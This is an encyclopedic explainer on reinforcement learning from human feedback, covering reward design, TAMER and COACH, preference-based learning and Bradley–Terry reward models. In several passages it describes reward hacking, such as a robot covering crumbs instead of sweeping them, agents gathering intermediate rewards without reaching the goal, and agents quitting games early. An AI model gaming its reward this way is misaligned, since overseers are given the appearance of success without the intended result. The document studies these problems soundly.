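# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in robotics, recommender systems and language models

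## Why rewards are learned from people, and the three parts of the method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of machine-learning methods in which people's judgements of a system's behaviour replace a hand-written measure of success. In the usual version, people pick the better of two attempts. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and further training adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well with that model. Researchers developed the method on robots and video games, and it became widely known as a late stage in the training of chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Recommender systems, which suggest videos, songs or products, developed in parallel and have mostly used clicks and viewing time instead of deliberate judgements.

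### Policy, trajectory, reward, return

Take a robot arm whose job is to wipe a kitchen table. Ten times a second it receives an observation (a camera image and the angles of its joints) and responds with an action, a motor command. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. It is usually a neural network, and training means changing the numbers inside that network. One whole attempt at the table, from the first observation to the last command, is a trajectory, and two seconds cut out of it are a segment, or clip. After each action the arm also receives a reward, a single number that rates the step. The sum of the rewards along the trajectory is the return:

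R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps from now counts for a little over a third as much as the same reward now. When γ is 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards.

Under most policies, the network gives each possible command a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over many attempts. The arm makes an attempt, the algorithm makes the commands that led to high returns more probable, and the process repeats. An on-policy algorithm learns only from the current policy's latest attempts, while an off-policy algorithm can also reuse old attempts or those of a different policy. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues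 (2023) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that on-policy training is usually more stable, but off-policy training gets more out of the same data.

All of this takes the reward as given. Somebody has to write it.

### Why the reward is hard to write

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks whose reward is hard to specify. For the table, the reward has to be a function of what the robot's sensors measure, and no sensor measures cleanliness. Suppose an engineer gives the robot one point for every crumb that disappears from the camera image and subtracts a tenth of a point per second. Sweeping twenty crumbs into a bin takes a minute and earns 20 − 6 = 14 points. Dropping a cloth on top of them takes five seconds and earns 19.5. With enough practice,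 an algorithm that maximises total reward will learn to cover the crumbs instead of sweeping them up.

The engineer could instead give a single point at the end, when the table is actually clean. But an untrained arm moves more or less at random and will almost never clean a table by accident, so nearly every attempt earns zero and the algorithm has almost nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards along the way. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that more intermediate rewards give the agent more chances to collect points for things that usually go with success but have no value in themselves. They cite agents that gathered intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that left a game early to avoid losing points. This behavior is called reward hacking.

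A hand-written reward can also work and still be slightly off. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives an example for a simulated robot that should do a backflip. The reward multiplies the speed of backward rotation by the sum of 1, 0.3 times the height, 0.1 times a term for the effort in the joints, and 0.05 times the backward speed. The team spent two hours on it. The robot did flip, but in the team's view much less elegantly than one that had learned from people's comparisons. This is only one example, but it shows the difficulty: the idea of a backflip doesn't determine those three weights, even though anyone who watches a clip can see whether the robot flipped. OpenAI describes the task as "simple to judge but challenging to specify", which summarizes the case for learning rewards from people.

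Recommender systems have the same problem in a different form, because they have plenty of data. A film service can record whether a person pressed play, reached the end and came back the next week, but these records don't show what the service would like to know, which is whether the person enjoyed the time spent watching or regretted it. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) note in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that recommenders have long raised the question of whether a system should respond to the preferences people state or to those their behaviour implies.

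The available measures of text quality are cruder still. For years researchers scored automatic summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues call ROUGE a rough proxy for quality in *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020). A summary of a court case, for example, can share most of its words with the human-written one and still get wrong who sued whom. The helpfulness of an answer to an open question is even harder to measure, since there may be no reference answer to compare it with.

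Requiring a numerical reward can itself be a problem. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) observe that in many real domains numerical feedback is missing, or designers make it up because the algorithm needs it. For example, a system that plans medical treatment would need a patient's death scored on the same scale as nausea.

Lambert and colleagues distinguish control, where a goal such as using the least energy has a definite best solution, from language, where a goal often has none. They see the method's main risk in the move from control to language. The distinction is useful, but the table and egg examples suggest that it also applies within robotics, since some robot tasks have a measurable goal and many household tasks do not.

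### When a demonstration does not help

A person who cannot write down a goal may still be able to demonstrate it. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy what a demonstrator did in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations, then trains a policy on it.

Both need somebody who can perform the task, and in robotics there is often no such person. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. The problem is worse in swarm robotics, where many small, cheap robots have to produce a result together. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag remark in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) that an expert can hardly put herself in the place of one robot in a swarm, and usually does not know what that robot should do, even though she knows what the swarm should achieve. Their later paper,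 *APRIL* (2012), adds that the expert can still often rank the behaviours the robots show her.

Inverse reinforcement learning is also limited because demonstrations do not determine a unique reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviours equally good, so it is consistent with any demonstration. Algorithms need extra assumptions to rule out such rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a policy learned from demonstrations struggles to do better than the demonstrator, and that people often do not act as they would want a machine to act.

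A person can judge which of two attempts at a task came closer without knowing how to do the task. But each answer carries very little information, at most one bit if the only choices are "left" and "right", while a minute of demonstration by the table-wiping arm would contain six hundred pairs of observation and action. Akrour and colleagues thought an expert could reasonably supply at most a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings. Much of the later engineering is aimed at learning more from a small number of answers.

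The case against demonstrations is weaker for text, because people can write good answers. Developers of language models do use demonstrations, and the objection is to relying on imitation alone. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* explains that a model that copies human writing also copies the poor writing, and that a model that predicts what a person would say may invent facts when it is unsure. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested how much comparisons add, using models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Learning from preferences did much better than imitation on tasks where answers can be ranked from worse to better, such as summarization, but made little difference where an answer is simply right or wrong, such as code that either passes or fails its tests.

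### Comparisons, reward model, policy optimisation

In the table-wiping example, the arm wipes many times, badly at first, and a program cuts short clips from the recordings. A person watches two clips at a time and picks the better one, and several hundred of these choices make up the set of comparisons. A second neural network, the reward model, gives every step in a clip a number. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two clips' totals into the probability that the person picks one over the other, and training adjusts the reward model until the clip with the higher total tends to be the one the person picked. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then optimises the policy, using the reward model's numbers as the reward. The improved policy produces new clips, the person compares some of them, and the cycle starts again.

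The method places a reward model between people and the policy to save human time. Reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues judged that having a person rate all of it would take too long. Once a reward model has learned from human feedback on a small sample, it can rate every step of every attempt. Kaufmann and colleagues list other advantages of learning the reward separately from the policy. Fitting the reward model is ordinary supervised learning, the best-understood kind of machine learning; engineers can test the model before any policy depends on it; and the policy can practise on attempts that no person has looked at.

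The split also creates difficulties that ordinary reinforcement learning does not have. If people keep making comparisons while the policy trains, the reward changes, and behaviour that used to score well may start to score badly. If they stop, the reward model has to rate behaviour unlike anything in its comparisons. Christiano and colleagues ran all three processes at the same time, with the output of each going to the next. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) explored updating both the reward model and the policy weekly with fresh comparisons.

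### Recommenders and language models as policies

A recommender system selects the few items a person will see next from a catalogue that may hold millions. In the terms used for the robot arm, the observation is what the system has on record about the person and the moment, such as past viewing, time of day and perhaps the device. The action is the item or list it shows. A trajectory can be one evening's session or a year of visits, and the designer's choice between them greatly affects what counts as a high return. The person is both the judge and part of the environment, which is not true of anyone in the robot example. Most of the evidence is implicit feedback, meaning behaviour such as a click or a return visit that the system records as if it were a judgement.

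A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). If we treat the model as a policy, its observation is the user's request plus the text it has written so far, its action is the next token, and its trajectory is the finished answer. Rewards are usually sparse. In OpenAI's summarisation work, for instance, the model received a single number as its reward after writing a whole summary.

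Unlike the arm, a language model does not start from random behaviour. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour its developers want, often answers that people wrote for the purpose. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that pretraining alone falls short because predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. In their system, InstructGPT, comparisons and a reward model came after supervised fine-tuning.

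### The names

The older name for reinforcement learning from human feedback is preference-based reinforcement learning. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to two papers that appeared independently in 2011. In one, by Akrour and colleagues, an expert ranked whole behaviours of a robot. The other, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* by Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, used rankings of the actions open to the agent, with the aim of letting agents learn from qualitative signals. Fürnkranz and colleagues used the full phrase in a title in 2012.

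The label RLHF came about a decade later. Askell and colleagues used it in December 2021 and cited the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues for the method, though according to the survey, that paper used the older name. The two labels meant the same thing at first, but usage has since become inconsistent. Some researchers use "preference-based" for methods that train the policy directly on comparisons and "RLHF" for those that first learn a reward model from the comparisons. Others use both labels for methods with a reward model.

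Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish preference-based reinforcement learning from RLHF by the kind of feedback each covers. Preference-based reinforcement learning covers only relative judgements, meaning comparisons and rankings of trajectories, states or actions. RLHF also covers numerical scores, approval or disapproval of a single behaviour, corrections, advice on what to do, comments in ordinary language, and implicit feedback. They present this distinction as their own reading of current usage. A recommender system whose reward comes from clicks can therefore count as RLHF, but a click counts as a comparison under the narrower definition only once somebody decides what the person preferred the clicked item to.

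### Timeline

| Year | Field | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Recommenders | Netflix offers a million-dollar prize for better predictions of its customers' film ratings |
| 2009 | Agents | Knox and Stone publish TAMER, a method in which a human trainer rewards an agent directly |
| 2011 | Robots and agents | Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues introduce preference-based reinforcement learning |
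| 2012 | Recommenders | YouTube begins to favour watch time over clicks in its recommendations |
| 2017 | Simulated robots and games | Christiano and colleagues combine comparisons of clips with deep neural networks |
| 2019 | Recommenders | Google researchers describe a YouTube recommender that uses reinforcement learning on logged behaviour |
| 2019 | Language models | Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI apply the method to continuing and summarising text |
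| 2020 | Language models | Stiennon and colleagues train models to summarise Reddit posts |
| 2021 | Language models | Askell and colleagues use the abbreviation RLHF |
| 2022 | Language models | Ouyang and colleagues present InstructGPT in March, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic present their assistant in April, and OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November |

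## From numerical scores to comparisons in early agent and robot training

Before researchers asked people to compare two behaviours, many asked for a numerical score. A trainer watched the agent (the robot or program that acts) and pressed one key for good and another for bad. The idea comes from animal training, where a trainer rewards closer and closer approximations of the desired behaviour. People can train an agent this way without programming or demonstrating anything, and can teach simple tasks in minutes. But researchers disagreed about what the scores mean, which is one argument for using comparisons instead.

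### TAMER

Knox and Stone presented TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2008 and gave a fuller account in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009).

The program first collects any signals the trainer has given since the last time step. If there are none, it skips the update rather than counting silence as a score of zero, because the trainer may have looked away, or may be satisfied and have stopped giving feedback.

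Next, the program works out which action the signal was about. This is easy in Tetris, where an action is the final placement of a piece and there is less than one action per second. It is harder in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car rocks back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. The program acts about every 150 milliseconds, which is faster than a person can respond. Knox and Stone assume a probability distribution for the delay between an event and the key press, and give each recent action a share of the credit equal to the probability that the trainer meant it. For Mountain Car, they treat every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. An action whose 150 milliseconds fall entirely inside that window gets 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%, of the credit.

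The program then adjusts a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the trainer's signal for action a in state s. In the 2009 experiments, Ĥ was a weighted sum of features, which in Tetris described how a placement would change the board. If the model predicts 0.2 and the trainer gives 1, the error is 0.8, and the program changes the weights in proportion to that error.

The agent takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not need to try random actions, because a trainer who dislikes an action can keep punishing it until another has a higher prediction.

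Nine people trained Tetris agents after two practice runs. By the third game, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. One earlier learning method cleared about 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. But methods that searched for good policies using the game's own score eventually did far better, and a genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Most of the human trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. The experiment is good evidence that scores from people make learning fast, but not that they lead to the best final performance.

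### Reward or action value

Later authors describe TAMER in two incompatible ways. Christiano and colleagues write that it learns a reward function, while Kaufmann and colleagues write that it interprets feedback as samples of the optimal action value. An action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy; for the optimal action value, that policy is the best one. An algorithm that uses a reward function has to add up rewards over time. Action values already include later rewards, so the agent only has to pick the action with the largest value.

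The original papers support the second description. The 2008 paper uses the phrase "reward function", which may explain the first, but its agent maximises only the immediate signal, on the assumption that the trainer has already taken each action's long-term effects into account. The 2009 paper adds that the trainer's function "is not an exact replacement for a reward function". However, Knox and Stone don't require trainers to report expected returns accurately; they only need Ĥ to rank actions as the trainer would. People close to the work have described the signal both ways. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, including Stone, called it a reward function. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), by a group that again included Stone, treated it as the action value of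 the policy the trainer has in mind.

The choice affects what an agent learns. Suppose a trainer gives the table-wiping arm +1 whenever it moves crumbs towards the bin, and gives no score when it moves them back. An algorithm that maximises the sum of these scores does best by pushing the crumbs back and forth forever. A TAMER agent takes the praised action each time and finishes the job. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which treating human feedback as reward often produced such loops.

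### Deep TAMER

A weighted sum of features is too simple a model for an agent that sees only a screen. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a neural network and tested the network on the Atari game Bowling. The input was the last two images of the game, a total of 51,200 numbers. One part of the network, trained beforehand on images from random play, compressed these to 100 numbers, so only a small second part had to learn from the trainer. The program also stored each feedback signal and reused it many times, because a trainer gave only about 1,000 signals in a 15-minute session.

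Nine people trained agents this way. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' own scores after seven minutes, and six of the nine ended up better than their trainers. The original linear version of TAMER learned nothing useful in the same time. Trainers tended to give feedback only once the pins had fallen, two to four seconds after the throw, so assuming a delay of up to four seconds worked better than the shorter delays Knox and Stone had suggested. Bowling suits live feedback unusually well because a throw has a visible result within seconds. Warnell and colleagues tested no other game.

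### COACH and the trainer's moving standard

TAMER assumes that the trainer's opinion of an action does not depend on how the agent usually behaves. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, and used a model that could adapt. MacGlashan and colleagues tested the assumption with a virtual dog. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and told them that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at walking to a goal without crossing certain cells. Participants scored each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). Each dog behaved as described for two rounds, but in the third every dog took the "alright" route, a safe detour. The first step of that detour received an average score of 9.8 for dogs that had been bad, −18.3 for those that had been alright and −10.8 for those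 that had been good.

The researchers concluded that feedback resembles an advantage, the amount by which an action beats the agent's current behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its current policy. The dog study strongly supports the idea that feedback depends on past behaviour, but it fits the formula less well. Under the formula, a dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero and a previously good dog that switches to the detour has a negative advantage, so the second dog should receive harsher feedback. Participants were, if anything, harsher on the dog that repeated its detour, though the difference was not statistically significant.

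COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", uses the trainer's score in place of the advantage in a standard reinforcement learning update:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

In this formula, θ is the policy's parameters, α is a step size, f is the trainer's score and π(s, a) is the probability of the action. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more probable. A positive score therefore makes the action more likely, a negative score makes it less likely, and a score of zero changes nothing. COACH has no separate model of the trainer.

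Now suppose the table-wiping arm can do one of three things with some crumbs: sweep them into the bin (worth 10), push them to the edge of the table (worth 6) or smear them (worth 0). At first it nearly always smears, so V is about 0, and a trainer who scores by advantage gives +6 for a push and +10 for a sweep. Later the arm sweeps nine times out of ten and smears the rest of the time. V is now 9, so a sweep earns only +1, and a push would earn −3. Once the arm always sweeps, the praise stops. What the arm learns from this depends on how its algorithm interprets the scores:

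| Interpretation of the score | Praise for sweeping fades to +1 | The trainer stops responding |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, with silence counted as zero | The estimate for sweeping drops below 6, and the arm returns to pushing | The estimate drops towards 0, with the same result |
| Action value (TAMER) | The prediction for sweeping drops below 6, and the arm returns to pushing | The program makes no update, and the arm keeps its current behaviour |
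| Advantage (COACH) | Sweeping becomes slightly more likely | Nothing changes |

With a step size of one half, a single +1 lowers TAMER's prediction for sweeping from 10 to 5.5, and the arm repeats its earlier mistake of pushing. The trainer will then punish the push, and the arm will eventually sweep again. The trainer could have avoided the repeated mistake by giving no feedback instead of faint praise.

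MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Using TAMER, they taught it to stay still when it saw a ball, with many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward. In the main tests, COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three and failed on the two that combined simpler behaviours. The comparison somewhat favours COACH, because the only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately used fading praise.

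*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to raw images in the game Minecraft. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH's theoretical guarantee was weaker than it had seemed, because the method can settle on suboptimal behaviour even when the trainer's scores are advantages. They proved that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges whether people score actions by reward, by advantage or by whether they fit the desired policy.

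Trainers also differ in how they give feedback. The 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues describes research in which some people mostly rewarded, some mostly punished and some hardly responded, depending partly on whether they had trained pets. In another study, the instructions people received changed what they meant when they gave no feedback. The designer of a scoring system therefore has to guess what kind of trainer will use it.

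### Rankings instead of scores

In the preference-based work that began in 2011, people compared behaviours instead of choosing a number. Akrour and colleagues had a robot demonstrate a whole behaviour, which an expert ranked against earlier ones. The program used the rankings to learn a formula for scoring behaviours. It then generated new policies, picked one that scored well and differed from those the expert had already seen, and demonstrated it. They tested the method on two small problems. In one, a robot had to find a location in a maze, and in the other, two robots had to synchronise their movements.

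The program, rather than an engineer, defined the features in the scoring formula. It grouped similar readings from the robot's sensors and motors into clusters, and described each behaviour by the fraction of time the robot spent in each one. The expert chose only how fine the clusters should be.

Cheng and colleagues ranked actions instead of whole behaviours. For a given state, their program tried each available action, followed the current policy to the end each time, and ranked the actions by their outcomes. One of their tests was a simulated cancer treatment with four possible doses and six steps. No person ranked the actions in that test; the preferences came from numerical utilities computed for each trajectory, as Fürnkranz, Park and colleagues explain in the journal version.

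In *APRIL* (2012), Akrour and colleagues tried to get more out of each answer. The expert only said whether a new demonstration was better than the best so far. To choose what to demonstrate, the program considered all the weightings w of the features that agreed with the rankings it already had, and looked for a behaviour with a high value of

average over w of max(w · u_new, w · u_best)

where u_new and u_best list the time spent in each cluster during the new demonstration and the current best one. Because computing this average exactly was impractical, the program approximated it.

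The tests were Mountain Car, whose state is a position and a speed, and a twelve-month version of the cancer treatment, whose state is tumour size and toxicity. After about 15 rankings, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning, which had started from an expert's demonstration. However, the rankings again came from a fixed rule instead of a human expert. In the cancer task, the rule ranked the treatment with the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity higher, which puts two very different harms on one scale, as a hand-written reward would. The rule also never made mistakes, so a real person would probably need to give more than 15 rankings. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag later allowed for experts who make errors or lose interest.

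Wilson and colleagues (2012) compared short trajectory segments, which is closer to what Christiano and colleagues did five years later. According to Christiano and colleagues, the earlier method assumed that people judge a segment by its distance from an unknown target policy, which was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Its feedback was synthetic, drawn from the same statistical model that the method used for learning. This made the test favourable, because the simulated judge fit the method's assumptions exactly. Christiano and colleagues also say that Akrour's group used hand-coded features, but this does not match *APRIL*, where the features came from clustering.

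Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2014), in a second paper titled *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the scoring formula altogether. Their evolutionary search used pairwise comparisons of sample trajectories to pick the best of several candidate policies with high probability. By 2014, researchers had several working algorithms for learning from relative judgements, but much of the evidence came from tiny tasks and simulated judges.

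### What comparisons gain and lose

The best argument for comparisons is that people don't have to share a scale. If one person rates two clips 3 and 5 and another rates them 7 and 9, a program that averages scores will treat them as disagreeing, although both prefer the second clip. Comparisons also help with the moving standard that MacGlashan and colleagues found. When a person compares two actions in the same state, the current standard cancels out:

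(Q(a) − V) − (Q(b) − V) = Q(a) − Q(b)

In the crumbs example, a sweep scores 10 and a push scores 6 early in training, but later they score 1 and −3. Both scores fall by 9, so the gap is still 4 and the comparison gives the same answer. The change cancels exactly only if both options start from the same state, as in Cheng and colleagues' rankings. Christiano and colleagues usually compared clips with different starting points, and acknowledged that this makes the answers harder to interpret.

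Comparing recorded clips is also more convenient, because a person can do it at any time, while a live trainer has to watch continuously and react within seconds. Christiano and colleagues point out that with COACH the agent learns only while the trainer is giving feedback, which is impractical when training is long. But these are mainly advantages of recorded clips and a learned reward model, which would also work with scores. TAMER also has a model, and its agent can continue after the trainer leaves. Warnell and colleagues note that the 2017 comparison method needed a simulator and about 10 million time steps of practice, while Deep TAMER ran on an ordinary laptop.

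A comparison doesn't necessarily take less effort than a score, since the person has to watch two behaviours instead of one. Short clips reduce that effort. Akrour's group had used whole trajectories, while Christiano and colleagues used short clips and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time. They also found comparisons easier for people than scores in some domains, and tested the two against each other.

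A comparison does not record how strong a preference is. A COACH trainer could press +4 instead of +1 to mark an important success, but "left is better" is the same answer whether the right-hand clip shows a missed crumb or a broken lamp. This matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a new grip lets the arm sweep perfectly half the time and smear the crumbs the other half, for an expected value of 5. The arm should push if a push is worth 6, but use the new grip if a push is worth only 2. In both cases, a person would rank sweeping first, pushing second and smearing last. The Bradley–Terry model relies on the assumption that people hesitate or disagree more often when two options are close. If they do, the proportion of people who choose each option indicates how far apart the options are, which recovers some of the missing information.

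## Fitting a reward model to comparisons

To learn rewards from comparisons, a program needs a formula that turns the scores of two clips into the probability that a person prefers one over the other, and a way to adjust the scores until the probabilities fit people's answers. Christiano and colleagues took the formula from statistics, used a deep neural network to produce the scores, and tested the result on much harder tasks than those in earlier preference-based work.

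### From scores to probabilities

In the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, every option has a positive strength w, and the chance that a person picks option 1 is its share of the two strengths, w₁/(w₁ + w₂). An option of strength 3 beats an option of strength 1 three times out of four. Rewards can be negative, so they cannot serve as strengths directly. Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted rewards in each clip, which gives the sums S₁ and S₂, and use exp(S) as the strength, since an exponential is always positive:

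P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂)))

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by exp(S₁) gives the second. This is the logistic function, and it depends only on the difference between the sums. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins.

The same formula follows from a simple model of choice, which Kaufmann and colleagues trace to work in psychology and economics. Suppose a person perceives each clip's true value plus a random error, and picks the clip that seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, the probability that they pick clip 1 is exactly the logistic function above. Errors that follow the ordinary bell curve give a different formula, the Thurstone model, with much the same shape. Much of the logistic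 version's appeal is that it has a short closed form that is easy to differentiate.

The formula also assumes that every moment in the clip counts equally, although Christiano and colleagues note that discounting within the clip would be reasonable too. Finally, it assumes that people judge a clip by its summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*.

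### The loss

If the reward model for the table-wiping arm gives three steps of clip 1 the rewards 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, and three steps of clip 2 the rewards 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the sums are 2.0 and 1.0. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is then 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.731.

Training needs a number that is small when such predictions fit the answers. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer:

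loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(clip 1 beats clip 2) + μ₂ log P(clip 2 beats clip 1)]

The sum runs over all comparisons. If the person picked clip 1, then μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. In the example, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313 if she picked clip 1, and −log 0.269 = 1.313 if she picked clip 2. For a tie, both values of μ are one half, and the loss is smallest when the two sums are equal. If the person cannot compare the clips, the program discards the pair.

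The derivative of the loss determines how strongly each answer pushes the two sums. If the person picks clip 1, training pushes S₁ up and S₂ down with a strength of 1 − 0.731 = 0.269. If she picks clip 2, the push is reversed and has a strength of 0.731. The lower the probability the model gave an answer, the more that answer changes it. Every step in a clip gets the same push, because the formula contains only the sum. One comparison therefore cannot show which moment made a clip better. The network can learn this only from many comparisons in which similar moments appear alongside different ones.

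Surprising answers are sometimes just mistakes. People press the wrong key now and then even when one clip is obviously better, but under the plain formula the chance of an error shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random. In the example, the probability becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708. The allowance makes little difference there, but it matters for large gaps:

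| S₁ − S₂ | Probability of clip 1 | Loss if the person picks clip 2 | Probability with 10% random answers | Loss if the person picks clip 2, with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.313 | 0.708 | 1.231 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 3.049 | 0.907 | 2.379 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 10.000 | 0.950 | 2.995 |

When the predicted rewards differ by 10, a single wrong key press gives the plain model a loss gradient of almost 1 with respect to that difference. With the allowance for mistakes, the gradient is less than 0.001, so the wrong answer barely changes the model.

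### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Suppose each clip has 25 steps and we add 0.1 to the reward of every step. Both sums rise by 2.5, from 2.0 and 1.0 to 4.5 and 3.5. The difference is still 1.0 and the probability is still 0.731, so we can't tell which version of the reward is right, however many such comparisons we collect. The constant cancels only because the clips are equally long. If clip 2 had 15 steps, its sum would rise by only 1.5, the difference would be 2.0, and the probability would be 0.881. Comparisons between clips of different lengths could help determine the constant, but researchers rarely collect them. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of benchmark tasks for preference-based methods, excludes them.

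The missing constant is harmless if every attempt lasts equally long, because it adds the same amount to every return. But it can reverse the goal if attempts can end early. Knox and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding two points to every step makes the agent earn one point for each step it stays away from the goal. Likewise, if the table-wiping arm's attempt ends when the table is clean, a small positive reward per step would teach it to leave the last crumb on the table.

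Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings from all their tasks, though they gave a different reason for doing so. An episode that stops when the robot falls over reveals that falling is bad, and they wanted people's answers to be the only guidance. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers often give tasks a fixed length partly because the standard model does so badly otherwise. In their grid worlds, where episodes could end early, the model performed "catastrophically poorly" until they added a fix.

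Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that comparisons can determine the scale of the learned reward, which Christiano and colleagues call arbitrary. If 73.1% of answers favour clip 1, its rewards must sum to 1 more than those of clip 2. The theorem also fixes the additive constant, because it allows comparisons between clips of any length, including a single step against nothing. But it requires unlimited data and people whose errors follow the logistic formula with a known amount of noise. In practice nobody knows the amount of noise, and a careful judge with small rewards can give the same answers as a careless judge with large ones. Kaufmann and colleagues note that telling them apart requires some reward whose true size is already known.

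The scale of the rewards is harder to determine when the judge never makes mistakes. With perfectly consistent answers, the model can always lower its loss by doubling every reward. The loss on a comparison is 0.313 when the two rewards differ by 1 and 0.127 when they differ by 2, and it approaches zero as the gap grows. The final scale then depends on when training stops and on any penalty against large numbers. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons can therefore carry more information than noiseless ones.

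Their results also show that short clips help determine the timing of rewards, which is partly undetermined when people compare only whole trajectories from the start. We could give the arm 5 points for picking up a crumb and subtract 5 for letting go, and the total would not change for any attempt that ends with an empty gripper. A clip that ends while the arm is still holding the crumb would reveal the difference.

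### Why the rewards are normalised

Before the policy uses the predicted rewards, the program shifts them to an average of zero and rescales them to a fixed standard deviation, a measure of spread. The scale of the rewards affects learning in practice, even though multiplying them all by ten doesn't change which policy is best. As in the COACH update above, the size of each change to the policy is typically proportional to the reward signal, so rewards ten times as large mean steps ten times as large. Many algorithms also add a small fixed bonus for varied behaviour, which becomes negligible if the rewards grow. In the later paper *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) describe deep reinforcement learning as very sensitive to reward scale. They say that their standard deviation of 0.05, which they found by trial and error,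 was important for stability, and they renormalised the rewards every 100,000 steps.

Normalisation is still common. *EnQuery* (2024), a method for teaching robots people's navigation preferences, normalises rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Setting the mean to zero is an arbitrary choice of the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. This is safe in tasks of fixed length, but if attempts could end early, a robot arm that earned below-average, and therefore negative, rewards would do best to end the attempt as soon as possible.

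### The 2017 system

Christiano and colleagues trained the policy, collected human comparisons and fitted the reward model asynchronously, so the policy kept training while people compared clips. They trained the policy with standard algorithms, TRPO for the robots and A2C for the games. They fitted the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far or, on Atari, to the latest 3,000.

| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
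|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps | 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps |
| Comparisons from the untrained policy | A quarter of the total | 500 |
| Input to the reward model | Current observation and action | Last four screen images |
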